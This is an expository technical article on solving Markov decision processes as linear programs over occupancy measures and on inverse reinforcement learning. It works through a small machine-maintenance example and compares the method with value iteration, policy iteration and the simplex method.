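# Linear programming over occupancy measures: solving Markov decision processes and recovering an agent's objectives

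## Markov decision processes, linear programs and the two tasks

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. Each choice brings an immediate reward and helps determine, along with chance, the situation in which the next choice is made. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as stock control and equipment maintenance. It is now the standard description of the task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the rewards it receives.

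One way to solve an MDP is to rewrite it as a linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns form an occupancy measure, which gives the discounted share of time that the decision-maker spends in each state taking each action. An observer who can see what a decision-maker does, but not what it is trying to achieve, can also use the equations in reverse to find the rewards under which that behaviour would be best.

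### The decision process

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify a discounted MDP by six items:

- a set of states s, the situations in which a decision can arise;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its face value;
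- a starting distribution μ(s), the probability that the process begins in state s.

At each step the agent (the decision-maker, human or otherwise) sees the current state, picks an action, collects the reward and moves to a new state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Earlier events can still matter under this assumption, because a modeller can include the relevant history in the state. For a conversational system, Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the whole transcript so far as the state, though this makes the number of states very large.

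A small maintenance problem illustrates all six items. A machine is either Good or Worn, and in each period its operator either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 1 | Worn with probability q = 0.5, otherwise Good |
| Good | repair | 0 | Good |
| Worn | run | 0 | Worn |
| Worn | repair | −c = −0.6 | Good |

The discount factor is 0.5 and the machine starts Good. A Worn machine earns nothing and never recovers by itself, so the operator has to weigh paying 0.6 now against earnings that begin one period later, when each unit is worth half as much.

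### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the entire history and may choose at random. A memoryless policy (many textbooks say "stationary") depends only on the current state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and randomised otherwise. The machine has four deterministic memoryless policies, since each of its two states has two actions.

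The value of a policy π from state s is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect:

v(s; π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

For example, a navigation problem might give a reward of 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise. A route of k steps then has value γᵏ, so the best policy follows the shortest path.

For a memoryless policy the infinite sum folds up into one equation per state:

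v(s; π) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′; π) ].

The value of a state is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The cautious operator repairs in both states. Starting from Good, the operator earns 0 forever, so v(Good) = 0. Starting from Worn, the operator receives a reward of −0.6 once and then moves to Good, so v(Worn) = −0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.6.

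Write v⋆(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, in which the agent takes the best action instead of the one that a given policy prescribes:

v⋆(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v⋆(s′) ].

For the machine, with "run" first and "repair" second inside each pair of braces, this reads

v⋆(Good) = max { 1 + 0.5 [0.5 v⋆(Good) + 0.5 v⋆(Worn)], 0.5 v⋆(Good) }

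v⋆(Worn) = max { 0.5 v⋆(Worn), −0.6 + 0.5 v⋆(Good) }.

These equations have exactly one solution. *Linear Programming* (Cevher, 2025) states the reason as a contraction property: if we put two guesses for v⋆ into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeated substitution therefore converges to the solution from any starting point.

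An agent that knows v⋆ can act optimally without remembering earlier steps or randomizing. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some deterministic memoryless policy is at least as good as every other policy, from all starting states at once. Their proof rests on the Markov property. Whatever a policy does in state s′ based on its memory of earlier steps, another policy could do when starting in s′, so the best achievable value from s′ onward is v⋆(s′) however the agent got there. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, whereas the machine's go down to −0.6, but the result still holds because shifting and rescaling the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies. Adding a constant k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all values by the same number.

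In principle, then, one could list the deterministic policies and compare them, but with 20 states and two actions there are already more than a million. The Bellman equation avoids the list, but it is non-linear because it contains a maximum, which the linear program removes.

### Linear programs

A linear program consists of variables, a linear objective to maximise or minimise, and linear equations or inequalities that the variables must satisfy. Goemans (2010), in *Lecture Notes for Linear Programming*, begins with a diet. A kilogram of grain 1 costs $0.60 and contains 5 units of starch, 4 of protein and 2 of vitamins. A kilogram of grain 2 costs $0.35 and contains 7, 2 and 1. A day's food must supply at least 8, 15 and 3 units. With x₁ and x₂ for the kilograms of each grain, the cheapest diet solves

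minimise 0.6x₁ + 0.35x₂

subject to 5x₁ + 7x₂ ≥ 8, 4x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 15, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The feasible region is the set of points that satisfy every constraint. Each inequality cuts the space along a straight edge (a flat face in higher dimensions), so the region is a polyhedron, or a polytope if it is bounded. Its corners are called vertices, and they are the feasible points that do not lie midway between two other feasible points. If the variables are non-negative and the program has an optimum, at least one vertex is optimal. In the diet problem, any mixture with enough protein has enough of everything else, so the region has only two vertices. One is 3.75 kg of grain 1, which costs $2.25, and the other is 7.5 kg of grain 2, which costs about $2.63, so the best diet is grain 1 alone.

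The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, exploits this by moving from vertex to vertex until no move improves the objective. In Goemans's worked example with three original variables, four moves raise the objective from 10 to its maximum of 154.

A linear program has no solution if its constraints contradict each other or its objective can improve without limit. *Linear Programming* (University of Illinois, 2016) gives the example of the constraints 2x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 2, which cannot both hold for non-negative x and y. Neither problem arises with the occupancy measures of a finite discounted MDP, because every policy gives a feasible point and no share of time can exceed 1.

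Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. In the diet problem the dual variables are prices. Imagine a merchant who sells starch, protein and vitamins separately at prices y₁, y₂ and y₃, and who must set them so that the contents of a kilogram of grain never cost more than the grain. The merchant wants to charge as much as possible for a day's requirement:

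maximise 8y₁ + 15y₂ + 3y₃

subject to 5y₁ + 4y₂ + 2y₃ ≤ 0.6, 7y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃ ≤ 0.35, and y₁, y₂, y₃ ≥ 0.

The answer is to charge $0.15 for a unit of protein and nothing for the rest, which brings in 15 × 0.15 = $2.25. This equals the cost of the cheapest diet because if a linear program has an optimum, so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal.

A short identity shows what the equality requires. Collect the grain costs in a vector c, the nutrient contents in a matrix A and the requirements in a vector b. Then for any diet x and any prices y,

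c·x − b·y = x·(c − Aᵀy) + y·(Ax − b).

If x and y satisfy their constraints, no term on the right-hand side is negative, so the diet costs at least as much as the merchant charges. The two amounts are equal only if every product on the right is zero. This condition is called complementary slackness, where "slack" is the amount by which an inequality falls short of equality. The diet can include a grain only if the grain's contents are worth exactly its price, and a nutrient can have a positive price only if the diet supplies no more of it than the minimum. Grain 1 can be included because its contents are worth 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which equals its price. The contents of grain 2 are worth only 0.30 and its price is 0.35, so it has a slack of 0.05 and the diet contains none of it.

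### The forward task

The forward task is to find the best policy when all six items of the MDP are known. Researchers began applying linear programming to this task around 1960. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, proposed using unknowns xᵢⱼ for the joint probability that the system is in state i and the decision is j. The version published in *Management Science* the following year, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, used inventory control as its illustration and suggested the technique as a possible alternative to Bellman's equations. Manne thought the link between two traditionally separate fields was interesting even if it saved no computation. A companion note in the same issue, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, used the properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution does not randomise.

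Manne's program optimised the long-run average per period. François d'Epenoux treated discounted rewards in a paper best known from its 1963 English version, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*. In *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962), Cyrus Derman showed that for several problems of controlling a finite system, the optimal rules belong to a restricted class and linear programs can find them. His 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, has a chapter on the frequencies of states and actions and on problems with additional constraints.

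Sources differ slightly on who formulated these linear programs. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (Sidford, Wu and colleagues, 2017) credits d'Epenoux and Guy de Ghellinck with turning the Bellman equation into a linear program. Cevher credits Manne with the version whose variables are state values, but the joint probabilities in Manne's own abstract belong to the occupancy version. The attribution matters little because the two versions are duals.

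### The inverse task

In the inverse task, an observer knows a policy, or has a record of the behaviour it produced, and wants to find the rewards or other parameters under which that policy is optimal. For linear programs in general, Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, start with a feasible solution and an initial guess at the costs, and change the costs as little as possible so that the solution becomes optimal. They trace mathematical programmers' interest in inverse problems to Burton and Toint's 1992 work on seismic waves. If waves take the quickest route through the ground, their arrival times give information about how fast they cross each zone.

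A solution is optimal for a cost vector exactly when some dual variables satisfy the dual constraints and complementary slackness. For a fixed solution, these conditions are jointly linear in the costs and the dual variables. The inverse of a linear program is therefore also a linear program if one measures the change in costs by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest of them.

Suppose somebody facing the grain prices above buys 7.5 kg of grain 2 and no grain 1. This is a mistake when grain 1 costs $0.60 and grain 2 costs $0.35, but it would be optimal at any non-negative prices for which grain 1 costs at least twice as much as grain 2. The nearest such prices are $0.60 and $0.30 if we measure distance by the sum of the two price changes, or about $0.633 and $0.317 if we measure it by the larger change. Prices of zero would also make the purchase optimal, since every diet would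 then cost the same. The purchase is therefore consistent with a region of prices, and the analyst's criterion determines which of them to select.

The MDP version of this problem developed separately in machine learning, where it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to LessWrong, Stuart Russell first posed it in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can inspect. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and used linear programming to select one. With no initial guess to stay close to, they looked for a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They identified the large number of candidate rewards as the main difficulty. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning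 and Artificial Intelligence*, classes their problem as inverse optimisation, with the reward weights as unknowns and the optimality of the expert's policy as the constraint.

An observer may already know the agent's reward and want to infer its discount factor or the constraints under which it acts. These problems can be harder. For example, an unknown discount factor multiplies the state values, which are also unknown, so the optimality conditions are no longer linear.

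In the machine example, the forward task is to decide whether a Worn machine is worth repairing at a cost of c = 0.6. In the inverse task, an observer who knows everything except c might see the operator repair the machine and try to infer c. If repair is optimal at one cost, it is also optimal at any lower cost, so the observation can put an upper bound on c but cannot determine its exact value. If the observer doesn't know the reward for running the machine either, the bound can only be stated relative to that reward, because multiplying every reward and cost by ten would leave the operator's best policy unchanged.

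## Writing the program and reading the policy from its solution

The variables of the program are the entries of the occupancy measure. For a policy π and a starting distribution μ, they are

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and Pr is the probability of the event when the agent follows π. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, and so do the entries of d. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe d as the result of averaging over time with a geometric distribution. In other words, pick a random step, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t, and d(s,a) is the chance that the agent is then in state s taking action a. For the machine, with γ = 0.5, the first period carries half the weight and the second a quarter.

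### The flow constraints

Write d(s) for the sum of d(s,a) over all actions, which is the discounted share of time in state s. The first period contributes (1 − γ)μ(s), so

d(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

To be in s at step t ≥ 1, the agent must have been in some state s′ one step earlier, taken some action a′ and landed in s. Hence

Pr(sₜ = s) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s′, aₜ₋₁ = a′).

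Substitute this into the first equation and take out one factor of γ. What remains of the sum over t is the definition of d(s′,a′), which leaves one linear equation per state:

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

These flow constraints require the mass leaving each state to equal its starting mass plus the discounted mass arriving. Summing them over all states gives Σd = (1 − γ) + γ Σd, so Σd = 1 and the program needs no separate normalization constraint.

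For the machine the two constraints are

d(Good,run) + d(Good,repair) = 0.5 + 0.5 [0.5 d(Good,run) + d(Good,repair) + d(Worn,repair)]

d(Worn,run) + d(Worn,repair) = 0.5 [0.5 d(Good,run) + d(Worn,run)].

The second has no starting term because the machine starts Good.

### From a feasible point back to a policy

The non-negative solutions of the flow constraints form the occupancy polytope. Every policy's occupancy measure lies in it, by the derivation above. A linear program over the polytope would be of little use, however, if it also contained points that no policy can produce. It contains none. Given any feasible d, define

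π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s) wherever d(s) > 0,

and choose any action probabilities at all where d(s) = 0. The occupancy measure of this policy is d itself.

To prove it, write d(s′,a′) as d(s′)π(a′|s′) in the flow constraints. They become

d(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ Pπ(s|s′) d(s′),

where Pπ(s|s′) is the chance of moving from s′ to s under π. The true state shares of π satisfy the same equations. Let e(s) be the difference between the two solutions. The starting terms cancel, leaving e(s) = γ Σₛ′ Pπ(s|s′) e(s′). Taking absolute values and summing over s gives Σ|e| ≤ γ Σ|e|, because the probabilities of leaving s′ for somewhere add up to 1. As γ is below 1, every e(s) must be zero. The state shares therefore agree, and multiplying them by π(a|s) recovers d(s,a).

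*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the match between memoryless policies and feasible points a bijection. This is true only if the agent reaches every state under every policy. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) state in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that a memoryless policy produces d if and only if it follows the ratio above in every state with positive mass. In the remaining states, any choice of action probabilities is allowed.

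In the machine example, if the operator runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one, the second flow constraint reduces to d(Worn,repair) = 0.25 d(Good,run). The two entries sum to 1, so d(Good,run) = 0.8 and d(Worn,repair) = 0.2.

| When Good | When Worn | d(Good,run) | d(Good,repair) | d(Worn,run) | d(Worn,repair) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | repair | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
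| run | run | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.667 |
| repair | repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| repair | run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who repairs a Good machine never sees a Worn one, so the last two policies have the same occupancy measure. The last column is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), for example 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68.

### Why memory adds no new points

The flow constraints hold however the agent chooses its actions, so the occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy satisfies them too. The ratio d(s,a)/d(s) then gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. RL Theory's online lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* use this fact to give another proof that memoryless policies suffice. Textbooks have long reported the equivalence for countable sets of states and actions, and *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes,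 2023) extended it to continuous ones.

History-dependent policies are common in practice. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) lists ensembles of policies and policies that change while the agent is learning. In a small ensemble, an operator might toss a coin once, before the first period, and then either always run the machine or run it when Good and repair it when Worn. The occupancy measure is the average of the first two rows of the table: 0.733 for (Good, run), 0.167 for (Worn, run) and 0.1 for (Worn, repair). The equivalent memoryless policy repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.1/0.267 = 0.375. This is less than one half because the machine is Worn more often under the policy that never repairs it.

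The two policies still produce different histories. After the coin toss, an operator who once leaves a Worn machine running will always do so, while the memoryless operator will eventually repair it. The policies match only in their discounted shares, so they score the same on any objective that depends on those shares alone.

RL Theory points out that the memoryless substitute also depends on where the process starts. Suppose the operator repairs a machine if it is Worn on delivery but never repairs it later. If the machine starts Good, the substitute never repairs. If it starts Worn, the first period puts mass 0.5 on (Worn, repair) and later periods put a total of 1/6 on (Worn, run), so the substitute repairs with probability 0.75 whenever the machine is Worn.

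### Why the vertices are deterministic policies

Suppose that d is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy and lies midway between two feasible points. Since no entry can be negative, both points must be zero wherever d is zero. Each point therefore comes from a policy that takes the same action as the original policy in every state it reaches. Those actions determine the occupancy measure, so both points equal d, and d is a vertex.

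For the converse, take a vertex d at which k states have positive mass. The columns of the flow constraints that correspond to its positive entries must be linearly independent. Otherwise, d could move slightly in either direction along the dependency without breaking a constraint, so it would lie midway between two feasible points. No mass flows into the other states, so these columns have non-zero entries in only k rows, and there can be at most k of them. Each of the k states needs at least one column, so each has exactly one action. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) similarly prove that, for much more general state spaces and undiscounted totals, every finite extreme occupancy measure comes from a deterministic memoryless policy.

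Some vertex is always optimal, so some deterministic policy is too. Solving the program finds one without listing all the vertices. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) constructs a two-step problem in which the first action leads to one of m states, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the agent then chooses between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of 1. The 2ᵐ deterministic policies all have different expected totals, but the program has only 2m + 1 variables.

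### Why the reward is linear in d

The expected discounted reward is a sum over time of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) times γᵗ r(s,a). Exchanging the order of summation puts all the probabilities into d:

Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s; π).

The left side is linear in d, with the rewards as coefficients. "Total reward" below means this scaled quantity. For run-then-repair it is 0.68, so the value of starting in Good is 0.68/0.5 = 1.36.

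The total reward is not linear in the action probabilities. If the operator always runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one with probability p, the flow constraints give a total reward of (1 + 0.7p)/(1.5 + p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.675, whereas a linear function would give the average of the values at p = 0 and p = 1, about 0.673. The probability p appears in the denominator because repairing more often also reduces the time the machine spends Worn. Milosevic and Scherf warn that when a neural network represents the policy, the map from its parameters to d is highly non-convex. A local optimum found by small parameter changes is then not guaranteed to be global, even though the problem is linear in d.

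### Solving the occupancy program

The occupancy program is

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the flow constraints and d(s,a) ≥ 0.

It has one variable for each pair of state and action. The machine has four variables and two equations, so two of the variables determine the other two. Take d(Good,repair) and d(Worn,run) as the free ones. The constraints then give

d(Good,run) = 0.8 − 0.8 d(Good,repair) − 0.4 d(Worn,run)

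d(Worn,repair) = 0.2 − 0.2 d(Good,repair) − 0.6 d(Worn,run),

and the objective, d(Good,run) − 0.6 d(Worn,repair), becomes

0.68 − 0.68 d(Good,repair) − 0.04 d(Worn,run).

Both coefficients are negative, so the objective is largest when both free variables are zero. This gives d(Good,run) = 0.8 and d(Worn,repair) = 0.2, and the policy read from the ratios runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one. Always running lowers the objective by only 0.04 × 1/3, or about 0.013. The polytope here is a triangle whose corners are the three distinct points in the table.

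### The value program and Bellman slack

The dual of the occupancy program has one variable v(s) for each flow constraint:

minimise (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

This program replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with one linear inequality per action. Cevher explains why minimising recovers the equation. If T denotes the operator on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, then a feasible v satisfies v ≥ Tv. Applying T preserves the inequality, so v ≥ Tv ≥ T²v ≥ …, and this sequence converges to v⋆. Every feasible v is therefore at least v⋆ in every state. Since v⋆ is feasible, it is the only optimum when all the weights μ(s) are positive.

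Papers disagree about which of the two programs to call the primal. Cevher gives that name to the value program, and Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give it to the occupancy program. Guo and Laurière also use the term "Bellman slack" for the amount by which an inequality in the value program exceeds equality:

z(s,a) = v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

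The slack connects the two programs. Multiply the flow constraint of each state by v(s), add the results and subtract the total reward from both sides. For any feasible d and any v,

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) = Σ d(s,a) z(s,a).

If v is feasible, every term on the right is nonnegative, so the value program's objective is an upper bound on the total reward of every policy. The bound is exact when every product d(s,a) z(s,a) is zero. This is the complementary slackness condition from the diet problem, and feasible d and v are both optimal exactly when it holds. So any action the agent takes with positive frequency under an optimal d has zero Bellman slack at v⋆.

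For the machine, the value program minimises 0.5 v(Good) subject to

v(Good) ≥ 1 + 0.25 v(Good) + 0.25 v(Worn)

v(Good) ≥ 0.5 v(Good)

v(Worn) ≥ 0.5 v(Worn)

v(Worn) ≥ −0.6 + 0.5 v(Good).

The optimal d has positive entries for running when Good and repairing when Worn, so the first and last inequalities must hold with equality. Solving those two equations gives v(Good) = 1.36 and v(Worn) = 0.08. The objective is 0.5 × 1.36 = 0.68, the same as in the occupancy program. The other two actions have positive slack:

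- repairing when Good: 1.36 − 0.5 × 1.36 = 0.68
- running when Worn: 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04

The slacks are the coefficients that appeared, with minus signs, when we eliminated variables from the occupancy program. By the identity at v⋆, any policy's suboptimality gap, the best total reward minus its own, is the sum over state-action pairs of its occupancy measure times the slack. Each slack is the reward lost per unit of discounted time spent using that action. Running a Worn machine loses little because the repair cost of 0.6 is close to 2/3, the cost at which repairing stops being worthwhile.

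### Mistakes in reading the solution

The ratio d(s,a)/d(s) is undefined in a state with no mass. Code that fills in a default action there will return a complete policy, but the optimisation did not choose those actions. Numerical solvers can hide the problem because they may return 10⁻⁹ where the exact answer is 0, and a ratio of two rounding errors looks like an ordinary probability. As Guo and Laurière point out, complementary slackness does not restrict actions in states that the agent never reaches. It is safer to use a policy that picks, in every state, an action whose constraint has zero slack at v⋆, because that policy is optimal from every state and not just on average over the given start distribution.

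The value program can also return wrong values if some starting weights are zero. Suppose the repair cost is 0.8 and the machine starts Worn. Repair is no longer worthwhile, so the operator leaves the machine Worn forever. Because Good has zero weight, the program minimises v(Worn) alone. Its optimum is v(Worn) = 0 with v(Good) anywhere from 4/3 to 1.6, although the true value of Good is 4/3. If the solver returns 1.6, both actions in Good have positive slack, as if neither were optimal. The usual fix is to give every state a positive weight, which leaves v⋆ unchanged but changes d and the total reward. In the original example, equal weights on Good and Worn give d(Good,run) = 0.6, d(Worn,repair) = 0.4 and a total of 0.36, with the same optimal policy.

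Ties between actions can produce randomised policies. At a repair cost of exactly 2/3, running and repairing a Worn machine are equally good, and every point on the edge between the first two rows of the table is optimal. The simplex method returns one end of the edge, but an interior-point method may stop in the middle and return a policy that repairs with, for example, probability 0.375. The operator doesn't need to randomise here, because choosing any one action with positive mass in each state gives a deterministic optimal policy, though side constraints can change this. Ties arise easily. RL Theory notes that listing the same action twice under different names is enough to create one.

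The last common mistake is to combine formulas with different scalings. RL Theory and Wu and colleagues omit the factor (1 − γ), so their occupancy measures sum to 1/(1 − γ). For the machine that means 1.6 and 0.4, with a total reward of 1.36. Either convention gives the same policy because the factor cancels in the ratio, but mixing them causes errors:

- If the starting term is μ(s) instead of (1 − γ)μ(s) and the modeller also requires the entries to sum to 1, the program has no solution.
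- If one program is scaled and the other is not, their optimal values of 0.68 and 1.36 look like a failure of duality.
- A tolerance of 0.01 on the scaled total reward allows a loss of 0.02 in value when γ = 0.5, and a loss of 1 when γ = 0.99.

Symbols also vary. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, uses d for the state measure and x for the state-action measure.

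### Finite horizons

If the process stops after a last step T, the best action can depend on how much time is left, so each step needs its own variables dₜ(s,a) = Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). Guo and Laurière write the constraints as

Σₐ d₀(s,a) = μ(s)

Σₐ dₜ(s,a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) dₜ₋₁(s′,a′) for t = 1, …, T.

Guo and Laurière's version also lets the transition probabilities vary with time. It has no discount factor, and the entries for each step sum to 1. There are T + 1 times as many variables. The policy is πₜ(a|s) = dₜ(s,a)/dₜ(s), the values become vₜ(s), and the slack at the last step is v_T(s) − r_T(s,a) because nothing follows it. They also show that a feasible d within ε of the optimum gives a policy within ε of the best, so the loss from stopping the solver early is bounded.

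With a horizon of three periods and no discounting, a repair in the last period costs 0.6 and brings nothing, so the operator runs the machine in either state. In the second period, repairing a Worn machine costs 0.6 and earns 1 in the third, a net gain of 0.4. The optimal operator therefore repairs a Worn machine in the second period but not in the third. The occupancy measure puts 1 on (Good, run) in the first period, 0.5 each on (Good, run) and (Worn, repair) in the second, and 0.75 on (Good, run) and 0.25 on (Worn, run) in the third. The total reward is 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.95.

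If policies may depend on time, memory of earlier states and actions still adds nothing. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) replace any history-dependent rule with one that, at time t in state s, picks each action with the probability that the old rule picks it given that the state at time t is s. Both rules give the same joint distribution of state and action at time 0. If they do so up to time t − 1, the state has the same distribution under both at time t, and therefore so does the state-action pair. These "memoryless" rules may vary with time, unlike the memoryless policies of the discounted problem.

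### Average reward

As γ approaches 1, the starting term (1 − γ)μ(s) fades from the flow constraints. In the average-reward problem d(s,a) is the long-run share of time without discounting, and the constraints become

Σₐ d(s,a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′), with Σ d(s,a) = 1.

The modeller now has to impose the second equation, because adding up the flow constraints only gives 0 = 0. This is essentially the program that Manne proposed. For the machine, running when Good and repairing when Worn have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the average reward is 0.467 per period. Always running gives an average of 0, since the machine eventually becomes Worn and stays Worn.

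The dual also replaces v with a single average reward g and a relative value h(s) for each state. It minimises g subject to g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′). Adding the same constant to every h(s) leaves the constraints unchanged, so only differences in h between states are meaningful. For the machine, g = 0.467 and h(Worn) is 1.067 less than h(Good).

This program is reliable if the MDP is unichain, which means that under every deterministic policy the process eventually settles into the same group of states, wherever it starts. In a multichain MDP there can be several such groups. With no starting distribution in the constraints, the simple program can put all its mass on the most rewarding group even if the agent cannot get there. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, give the standard correction, which adds a second set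 of non-negative variables y(s,a) and the constraints

Σₐ [d(s,a) + y(s,a)] = μ(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) y(s′,a′).

The new variables carry mass from the starting states to the states where the agent settles. In states that take up no long-run share of the agent's time, the ratio y(s,a)/y(s) gives the policy. In *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains* (1979), Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg showed that an average-optimal policy can be found by solving a single linear program.

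Even in the larger program, feasible points and memoryless policies no longer match. The machine is multichain because, if the operator repairs when Good and runs when Worn, it stays in whichever state it starts in. For a machine that starts Good, the point d(Good,repair) = d(Worn,run) = 0.5 with y(Good,run) = 1 satisfies all the constraints. Reading the policy from d gives "repair when Good, run when Worn", but under that policy a Good machine never becomes Worn, and its long-run share of (Good, repair) is 1. No memoryless policy gives the half-and-half split. An operator can achieve it by running the machine once and then following the policy read from d, which is a time-dependent rule of the kind that Derman and Strauch allow. Without further constraints the mismatch is harmless, since some deterministic policy is still optimal. But if the modeller has required the machine to be Worn half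 the time, the policy read from the solution will break that requirement. Atia and colleagues restore the match by considering only policies that preserve the groups of states in which the process can settle.

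## When the linear program is worth using: speed and side constraints

For an ordinary MDP, value iteration and policy iteration find the same optimal values as a linear program, and on most problems they are faster. The linear program is worth the extra computing time mainly when the modeller wants to limit some total other than reward, such as time spent on repairs.

### Value iteration, policy iteration and the simplex method

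Value iteration repeatedly substitutes the current values into the Bellman equation, and it converges to v⋆. Starting from zeros, the machine's values for Good and Worn are (1, 0), (1.25, 0) and (1.3125, 0.025) after the first three updates, and they converge to (1.36, 0.08). The contraction property also gives a stopping rule, because if the last update changed no value by more than δ, every value is within γδ/(1 − γ) of its limit. The third update changed Good by 0.0625 and Worn by less, so with γ = 1/2 no error exceeds 0.0625, and the largest is actually 0.055.

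Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, computes the exact values of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats both steps until no state's action changes. Suppose it starts with the cautious operator's policy of repairing in both states, which has values of 0 and −0.6.

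- In Good, running would be worth 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.85 instead of 0, so Good switches to "run".
- In Worn, running would be worth 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 instead of −0.6, so Worn switches to "run" too.

The new policy has values 4/3 and 0. Repairing a Worn machine is now worth −0.6 + 2/3 = 0.067, so the policy switches back to repairing it and is then optimal.

The simplex method switches the action in one state at a time. If every state has a positive starting weight, each deterministic policy has its own vertex, with exactly one positive entry per state, for the action the policy takes there. A pivot brings in one new entry and removes an old one. Every state must keep some mass, so both entries belong to the same state. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, credit Denardo with the match between policies and vertices.

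Dantzig's rule pivots on the largest improvement, which is the most negative Bellman slack under the current policy's values. From the cautious policy, the improvements are 0.85 in Good and 0.3 in Worn, so the simplex method changes only the action in Good and reaches the optimal policy in one pivot. Policy iteration needed an extra round because it also changed the action in Worn, using values computed as if the operator would keep repairing Good machines.

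With other pivot rules, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states. Littman and colleagues describe a family of problems, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, that is slow to solve if the rule is to change the action in the lowest-numbered state where a change would improve the policy. With N states, this rule goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies, whatever the discount factor. For 100 states, that is about 280 trillion policies.

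### Bounds on the number of steps

General linear-programming algorithms solve an MDP in polynomial time, but the bound depends on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on its arithmetic operations that depends only on the numbers of states and actions. Value iteration is not strongly polynomial if it must find an exactly optimal policy. For example, at a repair cost of 0.6, repair becomes the better action for a Worn machine at the third update. At a cost one millionth below 2/3, this takes eleven updates, and a cost even closer to 2/3, written with more digits, would take more. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) proves that value iteration is strongly polynomial if a nearly optimal policy is enough.

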